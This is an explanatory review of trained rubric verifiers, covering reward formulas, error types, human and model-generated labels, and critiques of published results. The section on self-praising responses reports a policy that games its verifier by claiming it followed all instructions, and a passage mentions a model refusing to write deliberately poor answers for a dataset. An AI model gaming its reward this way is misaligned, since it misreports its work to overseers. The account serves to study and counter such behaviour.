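# Trained rubric verifiers: how models learn to check responses against written criteria, and how far their verdicts can be trusted

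## What a rubric verifier does

A rubric verifier is a language model, or a classifier built on one, that reads a response and a list of written requirements and decides which requirements the response meets. AI developers use verifiers to grade work that has no single right answer, such as medical advice or a long research report, and to produce feedback for training other models.

The list is the *rubric*. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a marker's unstated sense of quality into explicit rules. Each item on the list is a *criterion*, often with a weight that reflects its importance. The verifier's decision on one criterion is a *verdict*, usually "met" or "not met". The *policy* is the model that writes the responses, and training adjusts it based on the verdicts. Rubrics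 can be long. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, has 2,593 expert-written criteria, about 26 for each task.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, includes a short example. During a longer conversation, a model wrote a list of hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. An expert wrote seven criteria for the list, and a human grader checked the list against each one.

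| Criterion | Human verdict | Grader's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommends five to eight hikes | met | There are eight |
| 2. Puts each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header | not met | The headers are only bold |
| 3. Follows each header with one to three brief paragraphs on the hike | met | Each hike has two |
| 4. Orders the hikes by average time, shortest first | met | The order is right |
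| 5. Gives the time at the end of each section | met | Every hike has one |
| 6. Writes the time in hours and minutes, in a set format | met | All times use it |
| 7. Replaces two trails from the previous turn with different ones | met | Both are gone |

A verifier has to reproduce the middle column. He et al. define it as a function that takes the prompt, the response and the rubric and returns a 0 or a 1 for each criterion. In this example, the correct output is 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The seventh criterion makes sense only in light of the earlier turns, so the verifier's input includes the whole conversation.

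### Neighbouring tools

A preference-trained reward model also judges responses, but in less detail. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person marked the better one, and it gives a new response one overall score. It might give the response about hikes 0.8, without showing that the headers were the problem. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that such models need many comparisons and tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting.

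An answer checker compares the final answer in a response with a known correct one, as in a mathematics exercise. Gunjal and colleagues treat it as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1. A list of hikes has no answer key, but a program can test some of the seven rules exactly. A few lines of code could check whether every time follows the set format, with less computation than any language model would need, but code can't judge whether a paragraph describes the hike.

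A rubric generator writes the criteria that the verifier applies. He and colleagues trained one for prompts that no expert had covered, and *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics, also keeps the generator and verifier separate. The distinction matters when tracing an error to its source. He and colleagues deliberately left factual accuracy out of the benchmark, and none of the seven criteria covers whether the trails exist, so even a flawless verifier could pass a list of invented ones. That error would come from the rubric, so improving the verifier would not fix it.

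### From verdicts to a reward

Seven verdicts have to become one number before they can rank a model or train it. Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the verdict is "met" and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the hikes score 6/7, or about 0.86. If the header had three times the weight of each other criterion, they would score 6/9, or about 0.67.

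Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Penalties enter the numerator but not the denominator:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the verdicts on a response about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. The response never told the user to call for emergency help, so it missed a criterion worth +10 for giving this advice in the first sentences and met a criterion worth −10 for omitting it. It earned 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation but missed 8 for a specific dose. The formula gives a score of (−10 + 7)/(10 + 7 + 8) = −0.12.

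Implementations treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each one to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official protocol as letting a single conversation keep its negative score and requiring only the average over all conversations to lie between 0 and 1. Two conversations that score −0.12 and 0.60 average 0.30 by the first method and 0.24 by the second, so the first makes a model whose worst answers are harmful look better.

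Other projects avoid negative weights by rewording their pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues word each one so that a response meets it by avoiding the pitfall, for example "avoids misinformation". A verdict of "met" then always counts in the response's favor. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) converts its pitfall criteria in the same way.

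He and colleagues trained with a harsher rule, which gives a reward of 1 if every verdict is "met" and 0 otherwise, so the response about hikes gets 0. This all-or-nothing reward raised the AdvancedIF score of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, from 51.4 to 58.1, while rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised it only to 53.6. The comparison somewhat favours the harsher rule, because the benchmark also credits only responses that meet every criterion. He and colleagues also tried an equal mixture of the two rewards and report an average of 55.7, but the three category scores beside that figure average 52.8. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so it is unclear whether the mixture did better than the fractional reward.

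### Two kinds of error

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* is a verdict of "met" when the reference label (the verdict that the graders take as correct) is "not met". A *false reject* is the reverse.

Suppose a verifier sees the bold headers in the list of hikes and wrongly marks the criterion as met. The fractional reward rises slightly, from 6/7 to 1, but the all-or-nothing reward rises from 0 to 1, and the policy learns that bold type alone is enough. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, inspected wrong verdicts from leading models and found two main kinds. In one, as in this example, the model treats a partly met criterion as fully met. In the other, it adds requirements that the criterion does not contain, which leads to false rejections.

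The all-or-nothing rule magnifies the effect of false rejects too. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and the errors are independent, a response that meets all seven criteria in a rubric gets the reward only about 70% of the time (0.95 to the seventh power). Under the fractional rule, the same response would lose 5% of its reward on average.

A negative weight reverses these effects. A "met" verdict then subtracts points, so a false accept lowers the score for a fault the response does not have, and a false reject leaves a real fault unpenalised. In the haemophilia case, a verifier that missed the fault weighted −10 would have raised the score from −0.12 to 0.28.

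### Degrees, and one criterion at a time

Some verifiers give partial credit instead of a yes or no. *ResearchRubrics* allows a three-level scale, and *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains research agents, uses five levels from 0 to 1 in one of its tests. Graders then have to agree on how much credit to give in cases such as a header that is bold but neither italic nor underlined. Peng and colleagues kept to binary labels because a graded scale has to be designed separately and needs much more subjective calibration.

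The evidence mostly supports them. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, all three judge models agreed more closely with human labels when scoring on two levels than on three. Part of that gain is arithmetic, because the binary version merges the two lower levels and so removes any disagreement between them. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the four criteria with ordered levels, the judge matched the reference label exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85% to 93%.

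A second choice is how many criteria the verifier checks in each call. The verifier of He and colleagues reads the whole rubric in one call and returns an answer to each question. *Autorubric* makes a separate call for every criterion so that one judgement does not affect another. Peng and colleagues measured how grouping criteria affects accuracy. On research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (word fragments), the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. On the records of coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens, every model they tested lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

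Splitting a rubric into separate criteria is not always better, though. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that, where completeness matters most, judges given the full detailed rubric did better than those given one criterion at a time, because omissions are harder to notice when each criterion is judged separately.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a judge that read all the criteria and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of a verdict on each criterion. With the same rubrics, written by OpenAI's o3-mini, a policy trained on these ratings scored 0.31 on a sample of HealthBench, while one trained on separate verdicts with fixed weights scored 0.26. With rubrics from GPT-4o, the scores were 0.32 and 0.30. The single rating may train a policy well, but it doesn't show which criterion the judge got wrong.

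### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to score a benchmark. The verifier applies the rubrics to several models' responses, and the total scores determine the models' ranking. A developer can also use verdicts to filter data. In rejection sampling, for instance, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring ones for further training. The third and most demanding use is to reward a policy while it trains.

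Three training methods come up throughout this work, for both policies and verifiers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers versions of all three. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce example outputs from the inputs paired with them. To train a verifier this way, a developer supplies a conversation, a response and a rubric as the input, and a grader's verdicts as the output.

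In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces its own outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind that received more, so it needs no example outputs. A verifier can supply the reward for training a policy. A verifier can also be trained this way itself. He and colleagues rewarded theirs according to the share of its verdicts that matched human ones.

*Distillation* means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) used a teacher with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to distill a verifier with 8 billion.

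### Why train one

A general language model can be prompted to act as a verifier, and many projects use only such a *prompted judge*. *Rubricon* compared four models with expert graders on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs and chose GPT-5 mini with a carefully written prompt. Over eight repeated runs, the model's verdicts agreed with one another on 97.2% of criteria. Training a verifier takes labels and effort, so it should offer some advantage over prompting.

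One reason to train a verifier is to reduce the computation spent on judging. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt, and their rubrics typically have 7 to 20 criteria. Judging each criterion separately takes 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt, or about two to six million for one pass through one of their 20,000-prompt sets. Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o labels that cost about $2.43. The classifier used 2.33 hours of judging time in a training run, compared with 24.98 hours for a prompted 8-billion-parameter model in an otherwise identical run. The total run time fell much less, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because the classifier doesn't speed up the other training steps.

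Another reason to train a verifier is to control which version is used. A benchmark score or a training run is hard to reproduce once its judge is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for o3-mini, the judge for the AdvancedIF benchmark, and 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 mini, barely two months after *Rubricon* appeared. Versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the models used for Xie and colleagues' labels and Gunjal and colleagues' rewards, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. Training solves this problem only for a developer who holds the model's weights, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of its models along with the originals.

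The last reason is closeness to expert judgement, though the evidence for it is more mixed. He and colleagues measured agreement with human graders by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 when prompted and 0.728 after training, but o3-mini scored 0.723 with prompting alone. Training therefore gave Meta little more than a verifier of its own that agreed with human graders about as well as a stronger prompted model.

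Rao and Callison-Burch report a larger advantage in a test on college chemistry answers. A small fine-tuned classifier agreed with the human graders on 86.8% of verdicts, compared with 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash prompted without examples and 80.7% with five. But the test covers four exam questions and 27 fixed criteria, with hundreds of graded answers to each question for training. Rubrics for language models usually change from one prompt to the next, so a verifier has to judge criteria that were not in its training data.

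## Training on human verdicts

The most direct way to get training labels for a verifier is to have people check responses against the criteria and record their verdicts. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a chatbot that looked up evidence on the web to answer questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind split good conduct into 23 plain-language rules, such as not making threats, and asked human raters about each rule separately.

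DeepMind asked each rater to try to get the chatbot to break one specific rule, and then to judge whether it had. The raters produced 14,576 of these dialogues, an average of about 630 per rule. DeepMind limited how much data it collected on sensitive rules to protect the raters' well-being, and a larger budget would not remove that limit.

A language model then learned from these judgements to classify whether the chatbot had broken a rule. Its input was a dialogue and the text of one rule, and its output was "Yes" or "No". Because the rule was part of the input, a single classifier covered all 23 rules. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward included both the classifier's output and the output of a reward model trained on raters' preferences.

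The classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85, meaning that about 85% of the time it gives a randomly chosen violation a higher violation score than a randomly chosen dialogue that follows the rule. A general classifier that did not look at separate rules reached 0.77. The raters also agreed with one another more when the question was specific (0.53 compared with 0.37, where 1 is full agreement).

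Both results favour asking about one rule at a time. But an agreement of 0.53 is well short of full agreement, and a classifier can't learn a clear boundary from labels that raters disagree on. An AUC also doesn't give the rate of false accepts or false rejects, which depends on how high a score must be to count as a violation. Glaese and colleagues also found that Sparrow broke its rules in 8% of dialogues when people tried to make it do so, but that figure measures the chatbot's behaviour, not the classifier's accuracy.

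### From annotators' verdicts to a trained verifier

Sparrow's 23 rules stayed the same, so raters could supply hundreds of examples for each. This isn't possible when rubrics change with every prompt. Researchers at Meta (He et al.) trained a verifier for such rubrics as part of a method called RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning). The verifier began as Llama 4 Maverick, the same model as the policy it would later judge.

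The labels came from Surge AI, a human annotation company. Its annotators judged whether the response met each criterion in the rubric and wrote a justification for each verdict. The verdicts on the seven hiking criteria are a published example of this data.

The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts. The model learned to reproduce the annotators' answers, including their reasons. This taught it the form of the task as well as the annotators' standards.

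The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts. The verifier now wrote its own reasons and verdicts, and its reward was the share of criteria on which its verdict matched the annotator's. In the hikes example, a verifier that judged all seven criteria correctly, including the faulty headers, would earn 7/7, while one that marked every criterion as met would earn 6/7.

This reward is easy to compute, because comparing two yes-or-no answers needs no further judge. But it doesn't fit well with how Meta went on to use the verdicts. The policy's reward was all-or-nothing, so when a response fails just one criterion, the policy's whole reward depends on that verdict. The verifier's training gives that verdict the same weight as each of the other six, so the verifier that overlooked the headers would lose only a seventh of its own reward while raising the policy's from 0 to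 1. He and colleagues report no test of a reward that gave such verdicts extra weight.

### Why annotators write reasons

A "not met" label alone teaches a verifier little. The criterion on headers asks for bold, italic and underlined text, and the label doesn't show which of the three was missing. The annotator noted that the headers were bold but not italic or underlined. The training example also puts the reason before the verdict, so a verifier trained on this format writes out the relevant evidence before it answers "yes" or "no".

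Written reasons also help the people who manage the labels. If two annotators disagree, their reasons show whether one of them missed a passage or read the criterion differently. Peng and colleagues compared models' justifications for wrong verdicts with human rationales to find out how the models had erred, which they could not have done with binary labels alone.

The two training stages use the reasons differently, though. Supervised fine-tuning trains the verifier to reproduce the annotator's wording, even where another explanation would be just as good. Reinforcement learning scores only the verdict, so the verifier can find reasoning that works better for it, but a correct verdict with a mistaken reason also earns full reward. Because this second stage doesn't use the written reasons, only the roughly 5,000 fine-tuning prompts needed them, and verdicts alone would have been enough for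 the other 14,000.

### What an F1 of 0.728 shows

He and colleagues tested the verifier on labelled examples that they had held back from training.

| Verifier | Training | F1 against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | None, prompted only | 0.515 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini | None, prompted only | 0.723 |

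Surge AI (2025), which has an interest in the result, reports a 41% improvement over ordinary prompting. That figure is correct for Maverick, but the company leaves out o3-mini.

He and colleagues conclude that both training stages are necessary, but the table does not establish this, because the second stage added data as well as changing the method. Some of the rise from 0.656 to 0.728 may come from the additional prompts. Meta would have had to fine-tune a verifier on all the labelled data and compare it with the two-stage verifier to separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data. A third run, with reinforcement learning alone, would have shown whether the fine-tuning was needed.

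It is harder to say how good 0.728 is. An F1 score combines two shares for whichever verdict it counts. If that verdict is "met", they are the share of the verifier's "met" verdicts that are correct (precision) and the share of truly met criteria that it marks as met (recall). A verifier that always answers "met" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the proportion $p$ of criteria that are met, so its score is

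$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

He and colleagues report an "average F1 score" of 0.728 for Meta's trained verifier, but they don't state which verdict it counts or how many of the labels are "met". If it counts "met" verdicts, a verifier that marks every criterion as met would score 0.75 when 60% of the criteria are met, and it would beat Meta's on any test set where more than about 57% are met. If the score counts "not met" verdicts instead, and those are rare, 0.728 is a much better result.

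F1 also doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. A verifier that is too lenient and one that is too strict can have the same F1, but a policy would learn different things from each. A later study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports the two error rates separately for the verifiers it compares.

The most helpful comparison for the verifier's F1 of 0.728 would be the F1 between two experts judging the same responses. If the experts reached only 0.75, the verifier would be close to the limit of what it can learn from the labels, whereas 0.95 would leave it much room to improve. He and colleagues don't report this figure. Peng and colleagues had two groups independently label every case in their benchmark, and the groups agreed on 90.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance,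 was 0.808.

That figure can't simply replace the missing one, because Peng and colleagues worked with research reports and coding records. Before labelling, they removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as those that ask for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date or a source. They also trained the annotators between a pilot round and the final one. Even so, the two groups disagreed on almost one case in ten, which suggests that a single annotator's verdict is an imperfect target in any domain.

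Meta's validation set is a held-out part of the same annotation effort that supplied the training data. If Surge's annotators tended to be lenient about, say, approximate word counts, the verifier could learn this habit and score higher on the test as a result, while o3-mini had no chance to learn it. The near-tie may therefore overstate how well the trained verifier compares with o3-mini, and an independent team's labels might put o3-mini ahead. A gap of 0.005 is in any case too small to rank the two models when the size of the test set is not given.

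*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, deals with this problem by giving its trained verifier a smaller role. The verifier is Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on 52,209 criterion-level decisions labelled by physicians. The benchmark's main scores come from a prompted GPT-5.1, in part because that model never trained on the physicians' labels. The Qwen verifier is used to check those scores, and a hospital or laboratory could also run it as a grader on its own machines. *ClinConsensus* reports that 47.1% of the fine-tuning labels are positive. A verifier that always answered "met" would therefore score an F1 of about 0.64 on data with the same balance.

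### What the policy gained

Meta wanted the verifier to agree with annotators in order to train a better policy. For policy training, Surge's writers supplied the prompts and Meta's rubric generator wrote the criteria. He and colleagues state explicitly that the training rubrics were synthetic, although Surge AI says that the human-written rubrics served as the reward. The difference matters for the verifier because the published example of its training data has an expert's rubric. The generator's criteria matched those of experts with an F1 of 0.790, as judged by another language model, so the verifier had to check some criteria that an expert would not have written, and its accuracy on those is unknown.

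The policy's score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4 to 58.1 under the all-or-nothing reward. The benchmark has more than 1,600 prompts, so a gain of this size is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. The judge was o3-mini, not the trained verifier, so the policy did not merely learn to score well with the model that had rewarded it. However, both models used the same judging prompt, and o3-mini agrees with human graders no better than the verifier does.

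Two other benchmarks give weaker support. On MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations that o3-mini also judged, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. On IFEval, where a program checks rules such as "use no commas", it rose from 89.9 to 90.0. He et al. consider IFEval saturated, and Surge AI argues that its rules have little to do with what people ask for, because a nonsensical research proposal can pass if it avoids the forbidden letter. Both points are fair, but the only result that did not depend on a language model's judgement barely changed.

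The scores for separate categories are less tidy than the averages.

| Policy training | Complex instructions in one turn | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

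The all-or-nothing reward improved every category. The fractional reward produced the best score on instructions carried over from earlier turns, but left the policy almost 11 points worse than the untrained model on complex single-turn instructions. He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the policy to satisfy the whole rubric, and that the fractional reward may pick up more noise from errors on individual criteria. Neither idea explains why the fractional reward did eight points better than the all-or-nothing reward in one category and almost 17 points worse in another. The table has one result per reward, with no repeated runs, so some of these differences could be chance. He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

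The mismatch in the last row may be a copying error, since the reported average is identical to the score in the first category. If so, the mixture scored lowest of the three rewards, at 52.8, although He and colleagues conclude that the fractional reward did worst.

### Responses that praised themselves

Early in Meta's experiments, the policy raised its reward by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the verifier gave those responses undeserved credit. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward without improving at what the reward is meant to measure.

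To fix this, Meta added two criteria to every rubric. They require the response to be clean, without odd additions such as lengthy self-evaluation, and complete, with no cut-off final sentence. These criteria have a strong effect under the all-or-nothing reward, because a response that praises itself now gets no reward. Under the fractional reward, the same response would lose only a ninth if the rubric had seven other criteria.

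He and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the extra criteria follows each joke with a note on which requirements it meets, then revises a joke and starts the whole list again. The policy trained with them writes five jokes and stops. Meta reports that the criteria fully solved the problem in its experiments, but it supports this with examples like this one and doesn't report how often the artefacts appeared before and after the criteria were added.

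The claim that training the verifier also protects against reward hacking rests on a similar comparison. Two policies each wrote an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party. The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier wrote a short, readable invitation. The other, which had untrained Maverick as its judge during training, wrote one that includes a count of its own exclamation marks, followed by repeated rewrites of the invitation.

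The invitation still does not follow the instructions. It has ten exclamation marks, though the prompt allowed five, and its opening paragraph has 34 words, though the prompt asked for around 50. It should get 0 by the standard Meta used for the reward. The jokes also miss an instruction, because the teacher wanted about half of them to mention fruit or vegetables and all five in the cleaner set do. These examples show that the policy stopped padding its answers, which is useful, but not that it met more of the criteria.

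It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the trained verifier. The second invitation contains self-evaluation, which the first extra criterion forbids, but He and colleagues do not say whether they used that criterion in the run with the untrained judge. They also found that the artefacts came back when they removed the two criteria, so fine-tuning does not seem to have been enough to stop them.

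The rise from 51.4 to 58.1 shows that the whole method works to some degree, but not how much of the gain depended on human verdicts. Meta could have settled much of this by training the same policy three times, with rewards from the fine-tuned verifier, Maverick without fine-tuning, and o3-mini, and having people grade the results.

### What human labels cost

He and colleagues do not give a price for their annotations, but Peng and colleagues report that their 2,458 cases took about 500 hours of skilled work and cost about $24,500. This is about 12 minutes and $10 per case, which covers two independent labels. Part of the expense is reading time, since the benchmark's coding records are as long as a short book. Another part is finding people who can do the work. Peng and colleagues tested several professional teams on a pilot set for each domain and kept only the most accurate, which scored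 above 90% in both domains.

At $10 each, the 52,209 decisions behind the *ClinConsensus* verifier would cost over half a million dollars. The true cost could be much higher or lower, because physicians are expensive but a medical answer takes less time to read than a coding record.

Having experts write the rubrics adds to the cost. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for the same project at about two cents each.

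The difference is just as large for verdicts. Xie and colleagues spent $2.43 on all their GPT-4o labels, about a quarter of the price of a single case in the benchmark by Peng and colleagues.

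## Training on another model's verdicts

Most open verifiers learn from the verdicts of a larger model, called the teacher, because human verdicts are too expensive for most groups that build verifiers.

A verifier trained on another model's verdicts learns to predict that model's answers, rather than a person's judgment of whether a response met a criterion. If it learns to do this perfectly, it also learns the teacher model's mistakes. If the test labels come from the same teacher, every copied mistake counts as a correct answer.

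### Prometheus

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) set out to replace GPT-4 as a grader with an open model. Outsiders could not inspect GPT-4, its owner could change it without notice, and a single comparison of models on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000.

Researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. Each rubric covers one quality, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss, and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions per rubric and five responses per instruction, one aimed at each score, with feedback justifying the score. The researchers used these 100,000 responses to train a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to write the feedback and then the score.

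In this data, GPT-4 received a target score first and then wrote a response to fit it, so the response may not deserve that score. When GPT-4 later graded similar responses without knowing the targets, its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74 with the targets (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Prometheus reached 0.86, even on rubrics that were not in its training data. Prometheus seems to outperform GPT-4 here, but Kim and colleagues point out that it had trained on the same kind of data. It may have learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when asked for a 3, which is a different skill from judging whether a response deserves a 3.

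Human graders provided a more independent test. On 45 responses, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.882. The sample is too small to show which was better, and it left out coding and mathematics, where Kim and colleagues expected GPT-4 to be hard to match. Prometheus also relied on having a reference answer. When the researchers trained a smaller version without one, its correlation with the target scores on new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.626.

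Prometheus had learned GPT-4's standards mainly for the kind of text that GPT-4 had written. On three test sets from other sources, its scores had a correlation of about 0.47 with GPT-4's, while GPT-4's repeated gradings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 with one another. Kim and colleagues suggest that the correlation was low because the outside prompts were much shorter than the ones GPT-4 had written for training.

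*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added the ability to choose between two responses. On four benchmarks for scoring and four for choosing, the new model agreed with people and proprietary judges more than any other open evaluator tested. Because the proprietary judges are also models, the result again partly measures agreement with other models.

### Labels made for contrast

Xie and colleagues built a dataset called PointRubric because they wanted yes-or-no labels on several criteria for the same response, which a 1-to-5 score on one quality does not provide. Its questions come from OpenRubrics, a public collection of prompts with rubrics and pairs of responses. OpenRubrics records which response in a pair is better, but not whether a response meets each criterion.

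GPT-4o condensed each rubric into two hard criteria worth 3 points each and four soft criteria worth 1 point each, for a maximum of 10 points. Each question has four responses, written to differ as much as possible.

| Response | Instructions to the model that wrote it | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-score | Meet every criterion in the rubric | 10.00 |
| Low-score | Sound authoritative, but miss the question and fail the rubric | 0.89 |
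| Partial | Follow about half of the criteria and clearly fail the rest | 6.39 |
| Unguided | Answer the question, without seeing the rubric | 8.47 |

GPT-4o wrote all the full-score and low-score responses and most of the partial-score ones, and a smaller OpenAI model wrote the rest. Xie and colleagues had tried GPT-5, but it often refused to write a deliberately bad answer or wrote one that wasn't bad enough. GPT-4o then judged every response on every criterion. With four responses to each of 1,042 questions and six criteria per response, this produced 25,008 labels.

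Xie and colleagues selected the 1,042 questions from a set of 2,902. They kept a question only if GPT-4o gave the full-score response all 10 points, the low-score response no more than 3, and at least one response a score in between. GPT-4o had also written most of the responses. The filter therefore removed questions where its grades didn't match the intended quality of the responses, and those questions probably included many of the hardest criteria to judge.

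The contrast also makes the labels easy to predict. A grader that marked every criterion as met in the full-score responses and unmet in the low-score ones would match about 96% of the weighted labels on those two types without reading the criteria. High accuracy on PointRubric is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can catch a header that is bold but not italic.

To check GPT-4o's labels, members of the research team judged 100 responses, a total of 600 decisions, without seeing its verdicts. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 90.9% of decisions, weighted by points. Most disagreements were about soft criteria, such as completeness and clarity. The overall figure understates these disagreements because the two hard criteria carry 60% of the points. If the humans and GPT-4o agreed on every hard criterion, their weighted agreement on the soft ones was only about 77%. Xie and colleagues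 acknowledge that GPT-4o's labels are a practical target and not the human truth.

### Three ways to read a verdict

Xie and colleagues used the labels to study how best to get a verdict from a small model. They tested Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Besides PointRubric, they used 1,500 science questions with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. These rubrics have 6 to 11 criteria each and vary more from question to question than PointRubric's. GPT-4o again supplied the labels.

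The obvious method is to give the model the question, the response and one criterion, and have it write its verdict as a 1 or a 0.

The model's probabilities offer a way to skip the written answer. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Xie and colleagues ended the prompt where the answer would start and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

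$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid q, y, c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid q, y, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ the response and $c$ the criterion. A positive $\Delta$ means "met". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns $\Delta$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, then $\Delta$ is about 1.10 and the score is 0.75.

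A linear probe ignores the model's answer altogether. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, called a hidden state. The probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to bring $p$ close to GPT-4o's labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

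The table shows macro-F1 scores on the science rubrics. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

| Model | Generated text | Yes/No probability | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

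The 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 0.443 when it writes its verdict and 0.835 when a probe reads its hidden state. Most of its written errors are false accepts, which make up 33.7% of all decisions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. The probe makes more false rejects, though (9.0% compared with 4.2%). In one case, a response said that stars release energy by turning hydrogen into helium, but the criterion also required it to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The model wrote "met", apparently because the response was on the right topic, while the probe correctly rejected it.

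Xie and colleagues conclude that small models contain the information needed for a good verdict but don't express it reliably in text. The probe needs little training, which supports this conclusion. It already reached 0.767 with labels for only 50 questions.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the probe learned from GPT-4o's labels and the other two methods did not. A model that tends to answer "Yes" to everything will do badly with the cut-off at $\Delta = 0$, whatever its hidden states contain. Training the probe corrects for that tendency. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on GPT-4o's verdicts. This raised the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts to 0.708 on the science rubrics. On PointRubric, they reached a weighted accuracy of 0.902, compared with 0.875 for the probe on the original model. Some of the gap in the table therefore comes from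 the labels rather than from the hidden states. Fine-tuning might have closed more of the gap if the training had matched the test, since the models practised giving all the verdicts on a rubric at once but were tested on one criterion at a time.

The probe's accuracy also depends on which models wrote the responses and which field the rubrics cover. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other model families, the probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A probe trained only on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical labels.

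### A policy trained on the probe's verdicts

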